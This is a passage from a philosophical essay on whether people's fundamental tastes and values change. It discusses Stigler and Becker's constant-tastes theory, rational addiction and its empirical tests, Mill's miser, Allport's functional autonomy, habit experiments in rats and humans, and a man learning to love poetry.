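Stigler and Becker explain fashion by the pursuit of social distinction, a commodity for which people's taste can stay constant even though they seem to change their taste in clothes, coming to dislike what they chose with pleasure a few years earlier. A person's distinction is the sum of what her social surroundings give her and what she adds by her own efforts. When her neighbours buy the new style, they gain distinction and she loses it, so she has to buy the style too if she wants to keep up. This fits the fact that fashions are common in things that other people see and that wear out fairly soon. There is more fashion in furniture than in houses, and none in car pistons. Stigler and Becker also expected people in rich countries to pay more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even if tastes were the same in both. Their account explains why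 she buys a new coat better than it explains why the old one now looks ugly to her even when she is alone.

Stigler and Becker also explain habit and advertising without a change in tastes. On their account, old people change their ways less than young people when the world changes because they have skills suited to the old world and fewer years in which to profit from learning new ones. They need not love tradition more. An advertisement gives the consumer information, true or false, about how much of some commodity she will get from a product. Someone who learns that certain berries contain vitamin C may start eating them to prevent scurvy, but she already wanted to avoid scurvy. Information therefore plays a part in the theory, though most of the explanations rest on prices, incomes and skills.

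### A claim about explanation

Stigler and Becker said that their thesis of constant tastes "does not permit of direct proof", and that economists should choose between constant and changing tastes by seeing which assumption yields more useful results. They admitted that they could not explain everything, and said they would welcome an account of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. They complained that economists invoke changes in taste when an analysis has broken down, and then stop looking for an explanation. An economist who has to find a change in price or income will keep looking. She also commits herself to the prediction that people will demand less of something when its price rises.

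Such an argument can succeed without establishing the fixed-ends view. A navigator can plot a course by assuming that the stars are points on a rotating sphere, even though there is no sphere. Similarly, constant tastes might be the best assumption for predicting purchases even if buyers' tastes actually change. The fixed-ends view is about what people value, so it needs evidence that the hidden commodities are what they actually want.

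The theory can be tested. An economist can estimate the elasticity of demand for music from how people respond when their wages or the price of tickets change. Suppose the estimate is 0.5, yet experienced listeners spend more and more time on music. Growing skill cannot explain this, since at that elasticity it should reduce their listening time. But Stigler and Becker propose using the elasticity to decide whether an addiction is beneficial or harmful, and a low one points to a harmful addiction. A defender of the theory could therefore say that listening had damaged these people's capacity to appreciate music. To rule this out, we would need a separate measure of skill, such as whether they can pick out a wrong note or recognise a theme when it returns in another key. If they can do this better than beginners, and still listen more despite an inelastic demand, that would be strong evidence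 against constant tastes.

### Rational addiction

Becker developed the idea further with the economist Kevin Murphy. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, describe a person whose utility at any moment is

u(y, c, S),

where c is her consumption of the addictive good, y is her consumption of everything else, and S is now a stock that represents her past consumption of c. The stock grows when she consumes and fades at a rate δ. She knows all this, and she plans her consumption over her whole life so as to get the most utility from it. The function u never changes.

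They call someone potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. Whether it does depends on two opposing effects. A larger stock makes a further cigarette more attractive, but it also makes each addition to the stock more damaging, which raises the full price of smoking. The first effect is the larger one when

(σ + 2δ) × a > b.

Here σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, a is how much a larger stock raises the value of consuming a little more now, and b is how fast the damage from each addition to the stock increases. People who care little about the future have a high σ, so they are more prone to harmful addictions. So are people in jobs where the damage to their earnings increases more slowly as the stock grows, because their b is smaller.

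When the first effect is strong enough, moderate consumption becomes unstable. For example, a smoker's stock next year might be half of this year's stock, S, plus this year's smoking, and her best plan might be to smoke 0.8S − 3 packs a week. At a stock of 10 she smokes 5 packs, which exactly replaces the half that fades, so she can continue indefinitely. At a stock of 12 she smokes 6.6 packs, her stock rises to 12.6, and she smokes more each year. At a stock of 8 she smokes 3.4 packs, her stock falls to 7.4, and she smokes less each year until she quits.

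Becker and Murphy use this instability to explain several familiar features of addiction. Few people smoke a little, because those below the threshold gradually cut down towards zero, while those above it smoke more until they settle at a much higher level. A divorce or job loss can start a lasting addiction by raising consumption long enough to take someone past the threshold. When strong addictions end, they end abruptly. Addicts also respond more to permanent price changes than to temporary ones.

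The model keeps each person's tastes constant over time but doesn't assume that everyone has the same tastes. In 1977, Stigler and Becker held that consistently assuming stable preferences rules out any discounting of the future. In the 1988 model, people discount the future to different degrees, and these differences help determine who becomes an addict.

The meaning of "constant" is also less clear in this model. A larger stock of past smoking raises the extra utility that a smoker gets from another cigarette. Most people would say that she has acquired a taste for cigarettes. In the model, her taste is the whole function u, which includes the effect of S, so it has not changed. In *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of economists' attempts to explain unstable preferences, Jacobs (2016) concludes that whether preferences are stable is, strictly speaking, a matter of definition. If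 behaviour changes, one can say that the utility function has changed, or find something else that changed at the same time and include it in the function.

### Cigarettes and milk

The main prediction economists have tested is that addicts respond to future prices. If cigarettes will be more expensive next year, a far-sighted smoker expects to smoke less then, which gives her a reason to build up less of a habit now.

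Early results seemed favourable. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, Chaloupka (1990) estimated demand for cigarettes among current smokers and people who had ever smoked, and found that higher prices would reduce consumption in both groups. Younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly than others. More addicted smokers responded more to price in the long run than less addicted ones. In the 1977 account, by contrast, a tax on a harmful addictive good has relatively little effect on how much addicts use. Both accounts hold tastes constant, so the difference must come from their other assumptions, and the success of one account does not automatically support constant tastes.

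In an influential 1994 test of the theory, Becker, Murphy and the economist Michael Grossman related cigarette consumption in one year to consumption in the year before and the year after. A positive link with the year before suggests a habit, and a positive link with the year after suggests that smokers look ahead. They found both links, as the theory predicts.

Ten years later, in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst applied the same test to goods that nobody regards as addictive, and it classified milk, eggs and oranges as rationally addictive. Using simulated data, they found that the test tends to give a false positive whenever consumption in one year closely resembles consumption in the next. A country's milk consumption changes slowly, so next year's figure is a good guide to this year's, whether or not any milk drinker is looking ahead. The test also gave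 false positives when demand caused even a small part of the variation in prices. They concluded that researchers will often be unable to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence using figures for total consumption over time.

A defender of Becker and Murphy could point out that they never confined addiction to drugs. They say people also become addicted to work, eating, television and other people. But if a test puts milk in the same category as cigarettes, a positive result for cigarettes is very weak evidence that smokers plan ahead.

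Economists have since improved on this test in two ways. One is to use a statistical model that relates present consumption to past consumption but leaves out future consumption. In simulations, this model does distinguish persistence from rational addiction. The other is to look for an event that changes future prices but not present ones. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi did this in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, after showing that the earlier results were very fragile. They used monthly consumption figures and looked at cigarette tax increases that American states had enacted but that had not yet taken effect. Consumption dropped when smokers could expect a tax increase but did not yet have to pay it.

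This is much better evidence that smokers look ahead rather than thinking only of the next cigarette. But smokers could look ahead without having constant tastes. Suppose a smoker expects smoking to change her values, so that in a year she will care more about cigarettes and less about her health. If she hears that a tax will soon make cigarettes expensive, she has an excellent reason to cut down beforehand. Her consumption would drop ahead of the tax, just as a rational addict's would. As Jacobs points out, preferences cannot be observed directly, so any test of their stability has to assume that people choose rationally.

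The difference matters for policy. If Becker and Murphy are right, a government should tax or restrict an addictive good only for the harm users do to other people, because users have already accounted for the harm to themselves. The fact that smokers cut down before a tax increase is not evidence for this conclusion, because people who regret their habit, or fear what it will do to their values, might do the same.

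### The deeper end that explains anything

For music, the deeper end was appreciation, for heroin it was euphoria, and for clothes it was distinction. Each proposal has some merit. But if none of them had worked, a defender of constant tastes could have proposed another, and it is hard to see what would have ruled it out. This was Ammann's main complaint about fixed fundamental values, which she thinks explain too much and therefore nothing. Jacobs makes the same complaint about economic models. He says that with a complicated enough set of preferences, one can make any sequence of choices fit constant tastes after the fact. If no observable factor explains the choices, one can assume that an unobservable one has changed. Jacobs gives the human capital in Stigler and Becker's theory as a prime example.

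In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley objects that to keep someone's tastes the same, we may have to suppose changes in her underlying beliefs for which we have no evidence. He argues that these suppositions may be just as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. For the heroin user, we have to suppose a stock of capacity that nobody has measured, a particular rate at which it declines, and an inelastic demand for euphoria. We could replace these three assumptions with the single assumption that she has come to want heroin more, although it tells us less about how much more she will take.

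Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, consider what it would take to explain every change of preference as the result of learning. We would have to describe the options so finely that a person's ranking of them never changed, and then treat each apparent change as her learning more about which option she would actually get. One difficulty they find is that she must have already given some probability to every outcome that ever comes to matter to her, so she can never have been unaware of one. Another is that learning in this model only rules possibilities out, which makes it hard to explain someone who switches back and forth between two preferences as her surroundings change, unless we add an enormous number of possibilities. The most serious difficulty is that she must have beliefs and preferences about a huge number of finely described options, so a theory that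 was supposed to be simple because preferences are fixed ends up requiring an implausibly complicated person.

The theory of commodities avoids some of these problems because it does not rely on learning alone. A skill can decline as well as grow, so a preference that depends on it can come and go. The theory also does not require a listener to foresee how music will sound to her after training, at least if we allow her to be surprised by how much her skill improves.

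Another of their examples causes trouble for both approaches. An alcoholic who is trying to stop drinking may refuse to enter a bar because he expects to want wine more than sobriety once he is inside. If his preferences were the same inside and outside, he could go in, talk to his friends and order water. A defender of constant tastes can reply that resisting wine is unpleasant when it is in front of him, and that he stays outside to avoid the effort. This may be true of some drinkers, but it doesn't fit a man who expects to give in gladly and stays outside to prevent that.

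*A model of non-informational preference change* describes changes that learning seems even less able to explain. A businessman survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. A man with racist preferences becomes friends with a new neighbour of another race and gives them up. The second man may well have learned something, for instance that his beliefs about the neighbour were false. But the businessman knew before the crash that he would die one day and that charities needed money. The explanation that he always wanted a meaningful life, and that the crash showed him how to get one, would fit equally well if he had bought a yacht instead.

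### Inventing changes of taste

Stigler and Becker's answer was that changes of taste are at least as easy to invent as hidden ends. They called such changes "a convenient crutch" for an analysis that has stalled, and claimed that assumptions about differing tastes had never illuminated any significant behaviour. A theorist who is free to say that the businessman's values changed in the crash, and that another survivor's did not, can explain whatever either of them does. Jacobs accepts that the charge of arbitrariness applies to both sides.

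This objection applies less to a theory that limits which changes can happen. In Dietrich and List's model, the properties that motivate a person can change, but the way she weighs combinations of them stays the same. The model could also fit almost anything if we were free to choose the properties afterwards. But suppose at most three yes-or-no properties can motivate her at a time. Three such properties have only 2³ = 8 combinations, so she can have at most eight levels of preference. If she ranks nine wines from best to worst with no ties, the hypothesis is false.

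Theories of constant tastes need limits of the same kind. In Becker's later work a person's taste for wine or classical music depends on what she has consumed in the past, but Dietrich (2012), in *Modelling change in individual characteristics*, points out that Becker gives no clear account of how. Dietrich derives possible rules from general principles. In the simplest one, a taste is a number s with a strength x, which measures how resistant it is to new experience. An experience pulls it towards another number s′ with a strength x′, and the new taste is the weighted average

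(x × s + x′ × s′) / (x + x′),

with a new strength of x + x′. Suppose a man's taste for opera is 2, with a strength of 3, and a good performance pulls it towards 10 with a strength of 1. After one performance his taste is (3 × 2 + 1 × 10) / 4 = 4, and after a second it is 5.2. The second changes him less than the first, because his taste has become more settled.

This rule could be wrong. It implies, for example, that the order of his experiences makes no difference. If a dreadful performance pulls his taste towards 0 with a strength of 1, one good evening and one dreadful one leave him at 3.2, whichever comes first. Anyone who thinks a bad first night at the opera can put a person off for life will expect the rule to fail, and could look for cases where it does. A defender of constant tastes who specifies how skill grows with listening also makes a prediction that could fail, and deserves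 the same credit if it comes true.

Even then, we may be able to describe a successful model with either changing or constant preferences. Dietrich and List show how to rewrite their own model with constant preferences. In the rewritten version, the person's ranking of the options as she perceives them stays the same, and only her perception changes from one situation to another. Both versions make the same predictions. Dietrich and List think psychology may have to decide between the two versions, because these give different accounts of what goes on in the person's mind.

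### What heroin does to the brain

Heroin acts directly on the brain. If preferences are states of the brain, as Strohmaier and Messerli assume, then a drug that alters the brain so markedly has an obvious way to alter fundamental preferences, and it would be surprising if it never did. A defender of constant tastes has to explain why heroin doesn't change these preferences.

The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since the 1990s that repeated use of addictive drugs sensitises the brain systems that make people want a drug, which are partly separate from those that make it pleasant. Craving can therefore grow while pleasure stays the same or declines. In Stigler and Becker's model, too, heroin use grows while euphoria falls, so this pattern doesn't show which account is right. But in their model the user takes more because she wants euphoria and needs more heroin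 to get it. If Robinson and Berridge are right, she may crave heroin far more than the euphoria she expects would explain.

One way to tell them apart would be to offer her the same euphoria from something else, at a lower price and with no other drawbacks. If she wants only euphoria from heroin, she should switch at once. Another way is to wait. If her capacity for euphoria recovers after years of abstinence, its price and her interest in heroin should both return to what they were before she started. If she still craves heroin far more than she did then, a change in price cannot be the whole explanation. A defender could add that memories or old surroundings also lower the price, but would need separate evidence for each addition.

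A change in the user's wanting would be a serious problem for Stigler and Becker, who claimed to explain addiction without one. It would be less serious for the fixed-ends view, whose defenders can set it aside as non-rational, like the effects of hormones. They cannot set the concertgoer aside so easily, because nothing bypassed her reason. She came to hear more in music by listening attentively, and if this changed what she values for its own sake, it did so by a process that most people regard as very sensible. The case for constant tastes is also stronger for her than for the heroin user, because her skill is real and we can measure it separately from her enthusiasm. Many people who can hear everything in a string quartet are bored by it, so skill alone does not make someone a music lover. But if she liked music from the start and now hears more in it, her better ear may be enough to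 explain why she spends more hours listening.

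## The miser: a means that becomes an end

A concertgoer may have liked music from the start, but nobody starts out liking coins. A man who was once poor saves them because they buy bread and coal, and forty years later he sits in an unheated room to avoid spending them. His derived preference for saving money seems to have become a fundamental value.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic discussion of such cases in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, so he had to explain why some people seem to desire virtue for its own sake. He compared virtue with money, which is originally no more desirable than a pile of shiny pebbles, since it is worth only what it will buy. But people associate money with the things it buys, and many come to want it for itself. Some want to have it more than they want to use it, and their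 desire grows even as they lose interest in everything they could spend it on. Mill thought people can come to desire virtue for itself in the same way. A child might at first tell the truth to escape punishment, and as an adult tell it even when doing so harms her greatly and nobody would have caught her lying.

### From association to attachment

Association is the process by which two experiences that regularly occur together become linked, so that the thought of one brings up the thought of the other and the feelings that go with it. The poor man gets a coin, buys bread and enjoys it. After many repetitions, he is pleased as soon as he gets the coin, and eventually he is pleased even when there is nothing he means to buy. This can happen without his ever reasoning about money.

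We can put numbers on this with a model of conditioning that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Let V be the strength of the man's association between money and pleasure, and λ the pleasure that actually follows when he gets some. Each time, V moves a fixed fraction α of the way towards λ:

new V = V + α × (λ − V).

Suppose α is 0.2, λ is 10 and V starts at 0. After one payday V is 2, after two it is 3.6, and after ten it is 8.9. If he then stops spending, λ falls to 0, and after ten more paydays V is back down to about 1. The model therefore predicts that a miser's love of money will fade because he never buys anything with it, whereas Mill's miser loves it more and more.

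In the model, the miser's enjoyment of counting his money can't be what sustains the association, because that enjoyment is only a product of the association and should fade with it. If the enjoyment doesn't fade, having money has become a source of pleasure in its own right, which is what we were trying to explain. So something other than association has to explain why he still loves money, even though association may explain how he came to love it.

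### Is money part of happiness?

Mill thought happiness was still the miser's only end. He said that someone who wants money for itself wants it as a part of happiness, and no longer as a means to it. He called happiness "a concrete whole", and money, like music or health, can be one of its parts.

This claim has two readings. On the first, the miser's end has stayed the same. As a young man he got pleasure from what his money bought, and now he gets it from the money itself. This fits Mill's definition of happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and his statement that people who desire virtue for itself do so because they find pleasure in having it or pain in lacking it. But if the miser wants money for the sake of pleasure, money is still a means. The philosopher G. E. Moore made this objection in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought Mill contradicted his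 own argument that people desire only pleasure when he admitted that they desire money in and for itself.

On the other reading, a person's happiness is the collection of things she wants for their own sake. This removes the contradiction, but it no longer keeps the end fixed. The young man's collection included warmth, food and company, and the old man's also includes money, a change that is harder to see when both collections are called "happiness".

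We can test which reading fits a particular miser by separating the money from the pleasure. Suppose a thief could replace the miser's gold with gilded brass without the miser ever noticing. The miser would count the brass for the rest of his life, with a total pleasure of 100. A lock would keep the thief out, but paying for it would leave the miser less to spend on comforts and lower his total pleasure to 95. If he wants only pleasure, he should do without the lock. If he buys it, he apparently wants the gold. A defender of fixed ends could reply that he is buying peace of mind. We could then offer him, for the same price, a drug that would make him forget about the thief. It is hard to imagine a miser choosing the drug.

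The miser's pleasure in counting his gold may even be evidence of a new end. The eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler pointed out that people often get pleasure from a thing because they already want it. This is not true of every pleasure, since a baby enjoys sugar without having wanted it before. But someone who doesn't care about gold gets little pleasure from counting it. If the miser enjoys his gold because he wants it, the enjoyment can't be his reason for wanting it.

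A man who has gone hungry may hoard only because he thinks he could easily be ruined again. If we guaranteed him an income for life, and he believed us, he would light the fire. Mill's description fits only a man who would still sit in the cold despite the guarantee. That man, when young, would have ranked a life with a warm room and an empty strongbox above one with a cold room and a full strongbox. He now ranks them the other way round, so by Bradley's condition for possible worlds, his fundamental preferences have changed.

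### Allport's functional autonomy

The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that means commonly become ends. He called a motive functionally autonomous when it has grown out of an earlier motive but no longer depends on it, just as a tree grows from a seed that no longer feeds it. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living still longs for the sea after he has become a rich banker. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when nobody would notice and high standards lose him money. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour, and becomes absorbed in the subject for life.

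Allport argued against psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few drives that all people share. William McDougall, for example, attributed a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac, an old man's philanthropy and a mother's care for her children to the same parental instinct. Sigmund Freud's followers traced a vast number of interests to sex. Allport objected that these theorists could not agree on a list of basic drives, and that many people seem to lack some of the drives supposed to explain everything they do. He also pointed out that Louis Pasteur forgot about food, sleep and his family for long periods while doing research, so it is hard to see how concern for any of them could have driven him.

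Allport's main point was that a motive's origin may have nothing to do with what sustains it now. One of his examples is a writer who traced his intense phobia to a locomotive that had frightened him as a child. He could then explain why he had once been afraid, but he was still afraid. If Allport is right, a defender of fixed ends can't show that a banker's love of the sea is derived just by showing that he first went to sea for the wages.

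But not all of Allport's examples show that a means has become an end. The sailor may have loved the sea from his first voyage and also needed the wages. If so, he has lost one of two reasons and kept the other, like Hume's man who exercises for both health and money. To show that an end is new, we also need evidence that the person did not have it at the start. The student is a better example, because at first he cared only about the timetable. But even he may have been curious all along about the questions the subject answers, and only later found out that it answered them.

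Critics of functional autonomy reply that some hidden reward still sustains the behaviour. The banker may miss the company on board, and the workman may enjoy feeling superior to his careless rivals. In 1942 the psychologist David McClelland raised another possibility, that the old motive has gone and the behaviour is dying out so slowly that it looks permanent. We can test for a hidden reward by removing the alleged one. If the workman's rivals all became careful and he still worked as carefully as before, he was not doing it to feel superior. The critic can always propose a further reward, such as pride in good work. But a person who is proud of good work even when nobody sees it already cares about good work, so this reward depends on the value it was supposed to replace.

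Allport discussed two objections. Behaviourists, who explained behaviour by learned responses to stimuli, thought that an apparently autonomous motive might be a reaction to some unnoticed cue. For example, an angler who had always fished in fine weather might feel like fishing whenever the barometer rose. Allport replied that this makes interests depend on chance cues, whereas people with strong interests seek out whatever is relevant to those interests. McDougall objected that if practising an activity could turn it into a motive, people ought to be passionate about walking and getting dressed, which they have practised more than anything else. Allport conceded that a skill stops motivating people once they have perfected it. He said that only unfinished skills and tasks motivate people, and that interests such as art, science and love last because nobody ever completes them.

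A defender of fixed ends could use this reply. If all motives are a striving for completion, as Allport says, perhaps everyone has the single fixed end of finishing what they have started. But this end could not explain why the student keeps returning to his subject instead of to a half-finished jigsaw.

### Spoiling the reward

Allport's evidence included rats that learned a habit when hungry and often kept performing it when full. Later experimenters developed this observation into a test of whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome, called outcome devaluation. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then gives it pellets without any pressing and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so that it comes to dislike them. Finally, the rat can press the lever again, but no pellets arrive, so it has to rely on what it learned earlier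 rather than learn afresh that pressing now has unpleasant results. If it pressed in order to get pellets, it should now press less than a rat that still likes them, but if it pressed out of habit, because it was in the cage with the lever in front of it, it should carry on as before.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another food whether they pressed or not. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an equally strong aversion to the free food. When the rats were tested with no food available, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the others. Both groups had acquired an aversion, so a general effect of illness can't explain the difference. The rats had been pressing to get a particular food, and in that sense their preference for pressing was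 derived.

Adams found a different result after long training. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes how, in 1982, Adams let some rats earn 100 pellets and others 500, and then made half of each group averse to the pellets. After 100 pellets, the averse rats pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets. After 500, they pressed just as much. When pressing earned pellets again, all the averse rats cut down, so the well-trained ones had also come to dislike the pellets and had been pressing for food they did not want.

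Repetition alone does not explain why the rats kept pressing. One of Adams's groups earned only 100 pellets but received hundreds more without pressing for them, and these rats also kept pressing after the aversion treatment. Nelson reports that when other experimenters trained rats on several actions for several foods, the rats remained sensitive to the food's value however long the training lasted. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that when food depended on the number of presses, rats' behaviour seemed to become more goal-directed with training.

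Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, suggests that whether a habit forms depends on how predictable the reward is. In his laboratory, rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, they were still pressing to get the pellets rather than out of habit, although in simpler set-ups a habit can form after about 360. About half of the tones had brought no pellet. When rats could earn a pellet during every tone, they did form a habit. Bouton proposes that an animal stops attending to what it is doing once it can predict the result. He also found that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a habitual action goal-directed again, so the rat still knows what pressing is for.

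### Three days of pressing buttons

In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (2009), Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty were the first to find this effect of long training in people. They rewarded 32 hungry volunteers with chocolates and corn chips for pressing buttons. Half did two eight-minute sessions on one day, and the other half did twelve over three days. Each person then ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant, and went back to the buttons for three minutes without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the food they had just eaten. The three-day group pressed about as much for it as for the other food, as if they had formed a habit.

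*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people by long training. Two of the experiments, one in New York and one in Amsterdam, closely copied the 2009 study with more participants. The table shows how much faster or slower people pressed in the final test than in training.

| | New York, 1 day | New York, 3 days | Amsterdam, 1 day | Amsterdam, 3 days |
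|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 31 | 24 | 27 |
| Average presses in training | 1,897 | 8,642 | 2,105 | 11,407 |
| Change for the food still wanted (presses per second) | +0.42 | +0.44 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| Change for the other food (presses per second) | −0.24 | −0.40 | −1.10 | −1.65 |
| Difference | 0.66 | 0.84 | 1.41 | 1.39 |

If long training created a habit, the difference in the last row should be much smaller after three days than after one. In Amsterdam it hardly changed, and in New York it increased slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. De Wit and colleagues acknowledge that three days may be too short, citing a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit.

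Two later attempts to reproduce the 2009 result also found no effect of longer training. However, most participants in both groups had kept pressing for the unwanted food, and the researchers suggested that a single day had been enough to form a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the food. They didn't have to eat it while full, and they might have been collecting it for later or trying to do well in the experiment.

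To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the food with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money, then told participants that one of the two would now cost them money. This time 71 of 107 students clearly changed their behaviour, including 40 of the 52 who had trained for three days but only 31 of the 55 who had trained for one. Those who changed less tended to find the prize that now cost money more pleasant, so some of them may have misunderstood the announcement and still been pursuing it. Critics of functional autonomy similarly suspected that people who seem to act without their old reward are still getting something they want, and they were probably right about some of these participants.

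### A habit is not yet a value

Even if experimenters could reliably produce habits in people, that would not show that a means can become an end. A well-trained rat presses a lever for a pellet it would refuse to eat, but that doesn't mean it values pressing. Someone who flicks a light switch out of habit, knowing the bulb has burned out, doesn't care about flicking switches. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) reports that repetition made participants' responses feel more automatic without making them more habitual by the devaluation test. Neither the feeling nor the test shows what a person values. Mill drew a similar distinction when he said that people can go on willing something from habit after they have stopped desiring it.

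We can tell a miser from someone who saves out of habit by applying the devaluation test twice. First we remove the reason for saving, perhaps by convincing both of them that they will never want to buy anything again. Both keep saving. Then we tell them that their savings scheme has started to lose money. The habitual saver may keep paying into it every month, but the miser immediately takes his money out and looks for a better scheme. He no longer saves for what money can buy, but he still does whatever will get him more of it, as people do when they value something as an end.

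A habit also depends more on its surroundings than a desire like that of Allport's sailor. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there but not in a meeting room. The sailor longs for the sea even when he is nowhere near it, and can plan a holiday to get there.

By these standards, much of Allport's evidence concerns habits or compulsions. He cites rats that keep taking a long path to food after learning a short one, and people with tics and phobias they would gladly be rid of. A craving for alcohol also belongs in this group if the drinker wishes he didn't have it. The workman, by contrast, would learn a new technique if it gave a cleaner joint, would be ashamed of a bad one, and wants his apprentices to care as much as he does. The button-pressing experiments could not have detected a change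 like his, because they gave people nothing they might have come to care about.

### When an activity fuses with its goal

In *A Structural Model of Intrinsic Motivation* (2018), the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues propose an account closer to Mill's. They argue that people enjoy an activity for its own sake to the extent that it has fused with its goal, so that doing it feels like achieving the goal. They expect this to happen when the activity and the goal occur together often and close in time, and when the activity serves only that goal. A person who walks for fresh air gets it while walking, but someone who walks to lower his blood pressure waits months for the result, so he is more likely to experience walking as a chore.

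In an experiment published in 2018, Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach tested whether the timing of a reward affects people's interest in a task. They asked people to look for differences between two pictures and promised everyone the same bonus, either right after the task or a month later. Once the bonus was no longer on offer, people who had expected it immediately were more likely to choose to continue the task. Woolley and Fishbach's explanation is that an immediate bonus creates a stronger association between the activity and the reward, which makes people experience the activity itself more positively.

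This result supports Mill's mechanism better than the habit experiments do, because the participants chose to continue rather than merely responding to a cue. But the miser's case is very different. The experiment measured interest in a puzzle soon after the reward, and the interest might have faded within a day. A defender of fixed ends could also say that people wanted enjoyment all along, and that the bonus made the puzzle more enjoyable.

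Rewards can also have the opposite effect, turning an end into a means. In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing with felt-tip pens, which they already liked doing. A week or two later, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had been promised nothing. Drawing had perhaps become something they did for certificates. A theory of fusion therefore has to predict when an association with a reward will turn a means into an end and when it will do the reverse.

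Fusion also differs from functional autonomy in what should happen when the original goal disappears. Suppose a woman walks to get fresh air, then stops caring about fresh air. She should lose interest in walking if the two have merely fused, but keep walking if her motive has become autonomous. An experiment could test this by fusing an activity with a goal, making the goal unappealing, and checking months later what people chose to do. We would learn much more from that than from a three-day button-pressing task.

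### Means that outlive their ends

Ordinary life still provides better evidence than the laboratory that a derived preference can become fundamental. The workman and the student are ordinary cases, and many people could name an interest that they took up for some unrelated reason. If fundamental ends are fixed, each of these people must either have had the later end from the start or be secretly pursuing some other reward. Either may be true of a particular person, but we have little reason to believe that one or the other is true of everyone. The laboratory evidence is too weak to show how the change happens, and the failures to produce habits in people are not evidence against the change, because a new value is not a habit.

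This is a serious problem for the objection Ammann considered, that shallow values change only to serve fundamental ones that stay the same. The miser's saving served his other ends at first but later worked against them. Allport describes a businessman, long since rich, who works himself into ill health and sometimes back into poverty for the sake of his plans. If he went into business for comfort and security, he is now destroying both, so those ends can't explain why he keeps working.

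A defender could answer that coming to value a means as an end serves the original ends overall, even if it sometimes goes wrong. Suppose a merchant is honest only because honesty is good for business. She makes 50 deals a year, and the effort and worry of deciding whether to cheat are as bad for her each time as losing $1. Cheating would benefit her in only one deal, by $20. If she comes to value honesty for itself and stops calculating, she avoids the equivalent of a $50 loss and forgoes $20, so she is better off by the equivalent of $30, even by her original standards. Mill likewise thought that life would have few sources of happiness if people could not come to love things they had first wanted only as means.

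An end can be useful to acquire without being a means. Honesty saves the merchant 30 a year, but that is not why she values it. Suppose the market changes and cheating would pay in ten deals, for a total gain of 200. Her original ends would favour going back to calculating, since that would still cost her only 50. If she has really come to value honesty, she will stay honest and think it worth the money.

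The fixed-ends view proper is harder to refute, because its defenders can say that association is not reasoning, and that the miser and the merchant both changed their ends without a reason. This seems right for the miser, who might agree if he could remember why he first wanted money. It is less convincing for the merchant. No argument led her to value honesty for itself, but her new desire involves neither of the mistakes that Hume thought could make a desire unreasonable. A defender can call her change irrational only by assuming that every rational change comes from reasoning, and her case gives us no reason to assume that.

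## Learning to love poetry: acquiring a new end

The miser and the merchant came to value something for itself without trying to, but Ammann's Garry sets out to do so. He gets little from poetry, decides he would like to appreciate it, and eventually does. Suppose this takes him two years. His friend Harriet, who loves poetry, lends him an anthology. He goes to a weekly class, learns some poems by heart and is often bored. By the end he reads poems most evenings, and he would keep reading them even if nobody found out.

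Garry seems to have gained a fundamental value, and he was thinking about what he was doing the whole time, so defenders of the fixed-ends view can't dismiss his change as thoughtless, as they might the miser's. But they can say that he always wanted pleasure and has found a new source of it, or that he loved poetry from the start without knowing it.

### Did he only want pleasure?

If Garry only ever wanted pleasure, he is like someone who learns that a yellow box she had ignored is full of chocolates. Either of them could have learned where to find pleasure from someone else's report. Suppose a psychologist who has never been wrong about anyone's tastes tells Garry on the first day that, with practice, poems will give him enormous pleasure. He now knows as much about where to find pleasure as he will in two years. He may work harder because of this, but he does not yet love a single poem.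 In *Beyond Words*, Ebels-Duggan (2017) points out that people often come to value something by experiencing it directly, and that in many of these cases no report of the reasons for valuing it could have made them fully appreciate it.

A defender of fixed ends can answer that Garry, like the concertgoer, needed a skill. This is plausible, since beginners miss most of what is in a poem. But the skill explains only why he can now enjoy poems. It doesn't show whether he reads them for the sake of the enjoyment.

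Ammann's own reply is that the appeal to pleasure predicts nothing. Suppose poetry would give Garry 30 units of pleasure over his life and jazz would give him 20. If he seeks pleasure, he should end up with poetry, or with jazz if the figures are swapped. But nobody knows the figures in advance, and afterwards we can only infer them from what he came to love, so fixed ends can be made to fit any outcome. A hedonist could do better by first finding out how much Garry enjoys puns and song lyrics. But then the prediction would rest on that evidence, and someone who thinks his ends changed could use it just as well.

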